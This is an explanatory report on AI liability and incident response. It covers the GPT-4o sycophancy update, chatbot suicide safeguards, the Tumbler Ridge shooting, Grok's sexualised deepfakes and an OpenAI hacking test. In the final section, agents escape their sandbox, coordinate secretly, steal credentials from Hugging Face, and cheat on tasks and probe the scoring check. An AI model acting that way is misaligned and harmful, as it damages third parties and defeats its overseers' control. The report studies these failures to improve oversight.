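The changes to the rules of evidence may help families most. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely. Osprey would have a strong reason to keep good test records, because the difficulty of explaining why its model gave a particular response would no longer protect it.

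The directive does not resolve every difficulty in the American cases. Its preamble excludes pure information, such as the content of an e-book, so companies may still argue that a chatbot's answer is information and only the software behind it is a product. If a company is based outside the EU, its importer or EU representative can also be liable, so a family has someone to sue in Europe.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

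In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that agreed with users far too readily, a tendency usually called sycophancy. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The update came two weeks after Adam Raine's death, so it can't have contributed to his death, but it shows how a model can become dangerous to vulnerable people while doing well on its tests.

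OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how that happened. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage of training, OpenAI combines several measures of a good answer, called reward signals. It had added a signal based on users clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI thinks this signal, combined with other changes that had each looked useful, weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy down.

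Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour. The company then gave it to a small number of users, who liked it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly concerned malicious users. They also covered questions about suicide and health, but no release test measured sycophancy.

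Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good numbers instead. It later called this "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's rules for its models had a section against sycophancy. However, OpenAI had no test for whether the model followed those rules on sycophancy.

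OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was a fast response, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

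OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement), as reasons to block a release even when it could not measure them precisely. This was its most important promise, because it lets testers' concerns count against a release even when the model scores well. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, and planned to let volunteers try some updates first. It said it would announce even small updates and their known limitations.

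### How often users are in danger

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had around 800 million weekly users, so this came to about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.05% of all messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

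OpenAI worked with clinicians to define signs of suicide risk, then measured how often they appeared in users' conversations. It warned that the figures were uncertain because these conversations are rare and small changes in the definition can alter the result. Some people who are planning suicide never mention it, and others write about it for a novel or a school essay. The estimate therefore gives a rough idea of the scale but does not show how many people will attempt suicide.

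OpenAI tested its safeguards on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, using software to grade the answers. A new version of GPT-5 met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the version released that August. In a separate comparison, clinicians found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o.

Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would be wrong, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty and ordinary ones should go better. The score also depends on OpenAI's standard for a good answer, and an outside group with its own standard could reach a noticeably different figure. Clinicians who graded the same responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

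OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Teenagers who talk to a chatbot for several hours a day depend on those safeguards. OpenAI later reported that the new GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

### California's SB 243

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was one of the first laws to regulate how chatbots respond to people in crisis. It applies to "companion chatbots", which give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Bots used only for customer service are exempt, so the law probably wouldn't cover Greenway's medicine assistant. Osprey should assume the law covers Pip, because Pip remembers earlier chats and talks about anything.

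The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, the operator must show users who express such thoughts a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must publish the protocol on its website.

If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly state that it is AI. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it has three further duties:

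- tell the user that they are talking to AI
- by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct

From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of crisis notices in the previous year and describes how the operator detects and responds to suicidal thoughts. It must not include information that identifies users. The office will publish the data.

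Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, and legal costs. A family therefore doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act, and proving that a required notice never appeared is much simpler than proving that a model's design was defective.

The law would not necessarily have helped Adam Raine. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had already referred him to help more than 100 times, which looks like compliance with the rule on notices. His parents' lawyers would have to rely on the vaguer duty to prevent harmful content. The annual count is also hard to interpret, since a high number could mean that a chatbot attracts many people in distress, that its detection works well, or that it shows a hotline to many people who don't need it. The duties to minors depend on the operator knowing a user's age, and a company that never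 checks may rarely know it.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others at a home and the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged an account's conversations about gun violence, and employees reviewed them. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's rule at the time was to contact the police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company decided the conversations did not meet that standard. It closed the account for breaking its usage rules and told the police about it only after the shooting.

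Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. On 26 February the company wrote to him about its changes. A user would no longer need to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to judge the risk imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts would help with hard cases, and Canadian police would get a direct contact at the company. OpenAI acknowledged that it would have reported the shooter's first account under the new rule. It had also discovered that the shooter opened a second account after the ban, and promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. Altman later apologised to the town.

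The provincial government was not satisfied and in July was considering legal action (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). In September it sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. It also alleges that OpenAI never delivered its promised reforms (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

Days later, the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it described as some of the shooter's conversations. In *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, Follman (2026) describes a chatbot that encouraged violent fantasies and explained how to get around its own safeguards. If that is accurate, OpenAI overlooked a warning sign and its product also made the danger worse, which would support a claim for defective design. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks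 B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources, so a court will need the original records.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). The federal government responded more cautiously, saying that a report on ChatGPT and Tumbler Ridge raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). In late November, Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) described further allegations that the chatbot had given the shooter practical advice about weapons.

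### When a company should call the police

Canadian privacy law allows, but doesn't require, a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life. British Columbia therefore has to persuade an American court that OpenAI had a duty to warn.

The best-known precedent is Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient had told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient. Its reasoning depended on the special relationship between therapist and patient, which a company doesn't obviously have with each of its hundreds of millions of users.

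OpenAI is already arguing, in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI employees had read the conversations and debated whether to call the police.

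The practical problem with a broad duty is false alarms. Suppose Pip has 10 million users, of whom 20 are planning an attack. Osprey's software catches 18 of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others. It will flag about 1,018 people, of whom about 1,000 will be harmless. The harmless people might include novelists, angry teenagers and people frightened by their own thoughts.

Human reviewers can greatly reduce the share of false alarms. If they clear 950 of the harmless users and keep 15 of the dangerous ones, Osprey will send the police 65 names, nearly a quarter of them real threats. All these numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a company should not forward every automatic alert, and why it can't use false alarms as an excuse for ignoring what its own reviewers have found.

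A mistaken report to the police can bring armed officers to the home of someone who is mentally ill and leave a note of the visit in police files for years. People may also stop telling a chatbot about dangerous thoughts if they expect it to inform the police, and some of them will have nobody else to tell. Data protection law is another reason to disclose no more than necessary.

These concerns are strongest for people who threaten only themselves. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. That rule is defensible for adults as long as the chatbot refuses to help them harm themselves and directs them to a crisis service. For a child, alerting a parent will usually be better than calling the police, unless the child is afraid of that parent.

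When a user threatens others, the possible victims have no say in how much privacy that user gets. A workable duty to report to the police would begin once a trained reviewer has read the conversations and found a serious risk of violence. The reviewer should not need a date or a named target, since people planning an attack may give neither. The threat should not have to be "imminent" either, because a plan could take months. The company could send the police only the relevant messages, record its reasons when it decides not to report, and publish the number of referrals each year.

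Banning a dangerous user's account is not an adequate substitute for referring them to the police. A ban keeps the user off the company's product for a while, but they can open another account or move to a rival's chatbot. The company then loses sight of them, and the police still don't know about them.

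## Grok's sexualised images: usage rules and the testing of new features

At the start of January 2026, the social network X threatened to punish users who asked its chatbot, Grok, for illegal pictures. By then, Grok had been turning photos of real women and children into sexualised images for more than a week. Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok and owned X, so the same company had built the model, released the feature and published the images.

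The trouble began in late December 2025, when xAI gave Grok a new image-editing feature on X, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Users could pick someone else's photo and type what to change, without that person being asked for permission. If they made the request in a public reply, the edited picture appeared beneath the original, where the person in it could see it. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the targets, and the edited photos were often ordinary ones posted online.

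xAI had had a warning. In August 2025 it released a "spicy" setting for Grok's videos, and a reporter at The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity.

### How many images Grok made

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had once sued. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. About 65% of the sampled images were sexualised, and 101 appeared to show children in a sexualised way. Scaled up to the full 4.6 million, this gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The second figure is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

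Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's method doesn't support a claim that strong. CCDH counted people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, and some of those pictures may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. It also didn't look at the requests, so its 3 million images include pictures of invented people and perhaps some of users who had edited their own photos.

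Other counts were lower. *The New York Times* estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), followed Grok's account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The total of 6,700 that Briefly gives for those two days is probably a misreading of the hourly rate.

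### What xAI changed, and what still got through

| Date in 2026 | What X or xAI did | What people found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | Warned users who asked for illegal content | Grok was posting about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on 5 and 6 January |
| 9 January | Limited image requests in replies to Grok to paying subscribers | Free users could still edit photos with a button on X, and in Grok's own app and website |
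| 14 January | Blocked Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users, and blocked more kinds of image where they are illegal | The flood on X subsided, but Grok's separate app still accepted many requests |

Reuters did the most useful test of the last change. Nine of its reporters gave the Grok app clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often writing that the person in the photo had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, a drop small enough to be chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests, so xAI can't easily argue that nobody knew how to build the safeguard.

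In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the platform. Hosting old images is a separate failure from generating new ones, and fixing it requires finding and deleting them as well as improving filters.

### What a usage policy can and can't do

An acceptable use policy is the part of a company's terms that lists what users may not do with the product. Most developers forbid fraud, malware, help with weapons, harassment, sexual images of real people without their consent, and anything that sexualises children. Users accept the policy when they sign up, but few read it.

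Suppose Osprey adds photo editing to Pip. Osprey can enforce its policy at several points. It can run a filter that catches forbidden requests before they reach the model, and train the model to refuse any that get through. Another filter can check the finished picture before the user sees it. Afterwards, Osprey can suspend the account, keep the evidence and tell the police.

X's warning in January relied on that last kind of enforcement. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X promised that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. But banning a user afterwards does little for a woman whose colleagues have already seen the image. xAI's own computers were making these pictures, so xAI could have stopped each one before it existed. The rule would be sensible for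 an ordinary photo site, which sees pictures only after users upload them.

Bans also fell far short of the scale of the problem. India's government sent X a formal notice for failing in its due diligence, as Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* notes. Indian officials later said that X had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. By Oh's count, Grok produced 3,500 sexualised images in about half an hour.

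xAI's policy at the time already forbade "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation or exploitation of children. Grok's own instructions were much looser. Ars Technica found that xAI's published guidelines for the model told it to assume good intent, and that the words "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. xAI had therefore written a strict rule for its users and a lenient one for the product, and the lenient rule decided which pictures got made.

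The strict rule was also vague about what counts as pornographic. A picture of a schoolteacher in a bikini is humiliating if she never posed for it, but many people wouldn't call it pornographic. The rule X announced on 14 January, against editing real people into revealing clothing, is far better because a tester can check whether the product follows it.

### What a test before release would have found

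A tester could have found this fault with one photo and a one-sentence prompt. Either xAI didn't run that test, or it saw the result and released the feature anyway. I doubt the public will learn which before a court or regulator publishes the internal records.

The size of Grok's safety team makes the first explanation plausible. The team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by *The Washington Post* and cited by Vergnolle. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

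A sensible test of photo editing starts from the ways people will abuse it. Osprey's testers would ask Pip to undress somebody in a photo, first in plain words, then in slang, in other languages and in small steps that each look harmless. They would try every button and app that offers the feature, since blocking these requests in one place may leave them working in others, as happened at xAI. They would also consider whether the feature should work on strangers' photos. If it only accepted pictures that users uploaded themselves, people could still abuse it, but they could no longer turn a stranger's post into a fake with one click.

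### xAI's defence

Musk argued that Grok makes images only when users ask for them, that it refuses illegal requests, and that the company fixes the fault at once if "adversarial hacking" gets around its refusals. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, adding "Literally zero."

He has a point about the users. They chose the victims and typed the requests, and many of them knew what they were doing. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create such an intimate image or ask for one. Laws also differ between countries, and a fake picture of an adult in a bikini is legal in many of them. X's block of 14 January went further than many of those laws required, and came about two weeks after the surge began.

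The rest of the defence is weaker. Most of the requests were ordinary sentences, not hacking. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that identifies child abuse material, had already reported finding topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 that users of a dark-web forum said they had made with Grok. Those users could have been lying about using Grok, but a company that had looked carefully would have answered the report directly. The law on child abuse images also covers more than nudity.

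### How governments responded

| Authority | Duty it relied on | What it can impose | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Assess the risk of illegal content, keep it from users and remove it quickly | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; a court can order blocking | Open since 12 January; narrowed on 14 October |
| European Commission | Assess and reduce the serious risks of a very large platform | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Open since 26 January; no decision by 3 December |
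| California's attorney general | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and unfair business practices | Court orders and penalties for each violation, if he sues and wins | Investigation opened on 14 January; order to stop sent on 16 January |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | National rules against obscene or illegal online content | Blocking | Blocked Grok in January; restored access by early February |

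Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later, but the UK's Online Safety Act was written mainly for services where users share content with one another. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could investigate pictures shared on X but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. A chatbot that talks to one user, doesn't search the web and can't make pornography falls outside the Act. The UK's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation into X and xAI that covers how they developed Grok and how people used it.

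Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok directly. Digital Policy Alert records a "behavioural audit" in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. By October, Ofcom had found a separate problem: some accounts with no proof of age could see pornography on X. X fixed it, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) now focuses on illegal content. Ofcom has made no finding against X in the case and aims to publish an update before the end of the year.

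The Commission's case is based on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues convincingly that Grok is either part of X or closely related to it, and that a platform shouldn't be allowed to leave a built-in service out of its risk assessment.

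Opening the case also stopped national regulators in the EU from acting on the same suspected breaches, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. They have to wait for the Commission, which can be slow. It opened a DSA case against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission had fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, but for breaking transparency rules.

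California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could move faster because he relied on laws against the images themselves and didn't need to assess a whole platform. In a letter of 16 January, he demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing the material, but he would have to go to court to collect a penalty.

Blocking was the quickest measure. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January. Malaysia did so a day later, after its regulator complained that X relied mostly on users to report abuse. The Philippines followed, and all three countries restored access after the companies promised safeguards. Blocking cuts off many innocent users and is easy to evade, but it gave these governments influence over xAI that a fine years later might not have.

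### The EU ban on nudification systems

The EU responded to the outrage by amending the AI Act, its general law on AI. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned certain systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The penalty can reach 35 million euros or 7% of annual turnover, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

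The legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans providers from offering two kinds of system. The first is a system intended to make such material, like an undressing app. The second is a general tool, like Grok or Pip, that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and from which people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material.

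The ban on intimate images covers realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexual activity. The lawmakers' explanatory notes, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. The ban would therefore not cover many of the bikini pictures that caused the outrage if they showed adults, although other laws on privacy or harassment might. X's rule of 14 January is stricter than the EU's on this point.

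The notes list suitable safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and pictures, and detecting abuse. The safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The law sets no pass mark like China's, but nobody can demonstrate a reduction without testing.

Suppose Osprey makes 3,000 varied attempts to get Pip to produce a forbidden picture of a consenting adult tester, and all of them fail. Osprey can then be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. If users make 50,000 such attempts a day, up to 50 pictures a day could still get through. Osprey would need to watch for them and correct the fault, as the law also requires. It would also need to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or adds a button.

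The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, enforces the AI Act for Grok. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office handles systems built by the developer of the underlying model and systems built into very large platforms. If a system is part of such a platform, then under the explanatory notes, the Office should begin with the platform's own DSA risk assessment. X's assessments left Grok out, so they are an awkward starting point.

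National authorities enforce the ban for most other apps. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to do so. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. The Commission is also consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

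Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new ban when it hadn't yet enforced the DSA. That doubt is fair for X, but the DSA requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, not from small undressing sites.

### Testing for images that are illegal to make

Osprey can test for fake nudes of adults using photos of staff who consent, much as the Reuters reporters did. It can't do the same for child abuse material, because in many countries making or possessing such an image is a crime, even if it is wholly artificial and made to improve a filter. A developer could therefore break the law by testing thoroughly whether its model produces these images.

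The EU's ban makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which covers people who had a legitimate reason to handle the material. According to the explanatory notes, this includes red-teaming to check whether a system complies with the ban. INHOPE, a network of hotlines that deal with such material, likewise refers to "authorised testing" in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026). But the notes don't bind courts and the defence depends on each country's criminal law, so Osprey's lawyers would still want written approval from the authorities before anyone ran a test.

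In November 2025 the British government proposed a law that would let it authorise AI developers and child protection groups to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. US federal law had no comparable exemption when the Grok images spread. In January 2026 Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, argued for protecting developers who test in good faith.

Developers can learn a good deal without making an illegal picture. Osprey can disconnect the image generator and count how many forbidden requests the model and its filters would let through. It can check whether its software recognises children's ages in ordinary photos. It can also keep sexual content out of the generator's training data. None of this proves what the complete system would draw if a request got past the filters, so authorised testers still need a lawful way to find out.

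## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face: an incident response day by day

To test how well a model can hack, a developer gives it practice targets in an isolated environment and switches off some of its safeguards. In July 2026, AI agents in such a test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI worked out what had happened nine days after the intrusion began and a week after Hugging Face stopped it.

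According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected passwords and keys for other internal systems. They also broke into a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used somebody's account at another service, which OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI's own customers lost no data. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

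OpenAI already had an incident response plan, staff on call and monitoring software. The report gives the times of many events to the minute, so readers can follow how the plan, staff and software performed.

### Late May: a team notices

In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had meant many of these agents to work alone. By 26 May, some had also found a way onto the internet, against the rules of their tasks. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw both the messages and the internet access.

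OpenAI hasn't said which team this was, whom it told or whether anyone stopped the training. The leaders who handled the next stage, in July, did not know how significant the messages were. Also on 26 May, agents on an unrelated task used strangers' accounts to create files on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. But if OpenAI had searched the records promptly in May, it might have found this activity and could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in.

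At this stage the plan needed only a simple rule requiring anyone who sees an agent cross a boundary to tell a named person in security the same day. That person would then decide whether to stop the run, write down why, and check whether other agents were doing the same. The rule must be explicit that boundary crossings go to security, because many people who notice something odd in an experiment will assume it is a bug for their own team to fix.

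### 27 June: the alert that changed nothing

On the evening of Friday 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the internal software service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network, which responders traced to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They found the agents using an improvised message board and moving through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

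This looks like the worst decision of the episode, because the responders had most of the important facts. Stopping ExploitGym would have lost OpenAI some computing time and delayed a result. Unlike switching off ChatGPT, it would not have cut off any customers.

In fairness to the people on call, an agent that probes a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent doing its job, and security staff see many alerts that come to nothing. That is a good reason not to leave the decision whether to stop to their judgment on a Saturday. A better plan would make stopping the default whenever agents act outside their assigned environment and require a senior person to approve continuing.

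### 5 to 7 July: a quick repair and an early restart

Late on 4 July, the agents used the software service so heavily that it crashed. While restoring it the next day, responders found accounts and programs that only an intruder with administrator powers could have put there, and at 19:50 UTC they opened a security incident. They took the service offline, saved a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The same day, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

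By the standards of an ordinary break-in, the response was good. The responders contained the damage, kept the evidence and told the supplier within a day, but they didn't establish how far the problem went. The team in May and the responders of 27 June had known about the message board. Yet OpenAI wrote, in a post published alongside the report, that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to the leaders in charge on 5 July. A search for earlier alerts involving the same service would have led them to the board.

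OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, which was still the afternoon of 7 July in San Francisco, agents reached the internet again. By 16:01 they had a new message board.

OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and the agents found others. A plan cannot guarantee that every flaw will be found before a restart. It can require people to try to break out of the repaired environment first, somebody who has read all the earlier alerts to approve the restart, and close monitoring for the first few days. OpenAI was already monitoring the chains of thought in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests, even though they combined its most persistent agents with reduced safeguards.

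### 11 to 17 July: Hugging Face responds

The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, so it took roughly two days to find and stop an intrusion by attackers it knew nothing about.

Hugging Face published its account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company's AI-assisted alert system had spotted the intrusion by connecting several signals. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the case to law enforcement. They advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution. They also changed the alert system so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

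Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers. It advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need one.

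At that point Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. It said the agents seemed to be using a tool built for security research. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI had recently launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test, and on 5 July it found that earlier agents had taken over an internal service. With hindsight, it should have checked its own records as soon as it read the disclosure. Nobody had reported a case like this before, so its failure to check is easier to forgive than the decision of 27 June. Every developer that tests hacking agents should now include that check in its plan.

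### 19 to 21 July: OpenAI finds out

An alert unrelated to Hugging Face finally led OpenAI to the answer. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. in San Francisco), a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the internal software service. The activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and gained administrator control of a research cluster. A button that halts every run of a given test would have helped a great deal that morning, and OpenAI has since started building one.

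Overnight, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also found login details for Hugging Face among the saved files, and on 20 July they asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out as a favourite detail that OpenAI learned it was responsible by trying to be helpful. Hugging Face had also seen the address of one of OpenAI's servers in its investigation.

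OpenAI told Hugging Face that day about the probable connection and made a public statement on 21 July. Once it understood the facts, it acted quickly and didn't try to hide its role.

Shutting down the research model behind most of the attack took longer. Staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work using that family of models. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and models derived from it. On 29 July OpenAI found one more version from the family still running. To shut down a model quickly, a company needs to keep a list of where every copy is running.

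| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees agents on the internet, about 26 May | OpenAI takes the internal service offline, 5 July | About 40 days |
| Alert of 27 June | OpenAI takes the service offline, 5 July | 8 days |
| Alert of 27 June | Agents extract the first secrets from Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 days |
| First secrets extracted, 11 July | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
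| Alert of 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI connects it to its own agents, 20 July | 4 days |
| First secrets extracted, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | Public statement, 21 July | 1 day |
| Public statement, 21 July | Technical report, 26 August | 36 days |

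OpenAI could easily have met a 72-hour reporting deadline running from discovery on 20 July, whatever the law required it to report. Almost all the lost time came before discovery. The most useful deadline would have been an internal one for the first person who noticed something to tell the person with the power to stop it.

OpenAI concedes in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should" instead of "could". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either document, but it's a reasonable inference. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June and kept them stopped until it understood the message board, the July attack would probably not have happened.

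### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited outsiders to study how its agents had behaved. Two staff members from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent a total of six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI asked them back twice and gave them more data each time, which they say greatly improved their report.

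According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as set. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. They then spent days looking for ways around a check on how they had got those answers, in case the scoring program included one. The reviewers think most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn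 how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

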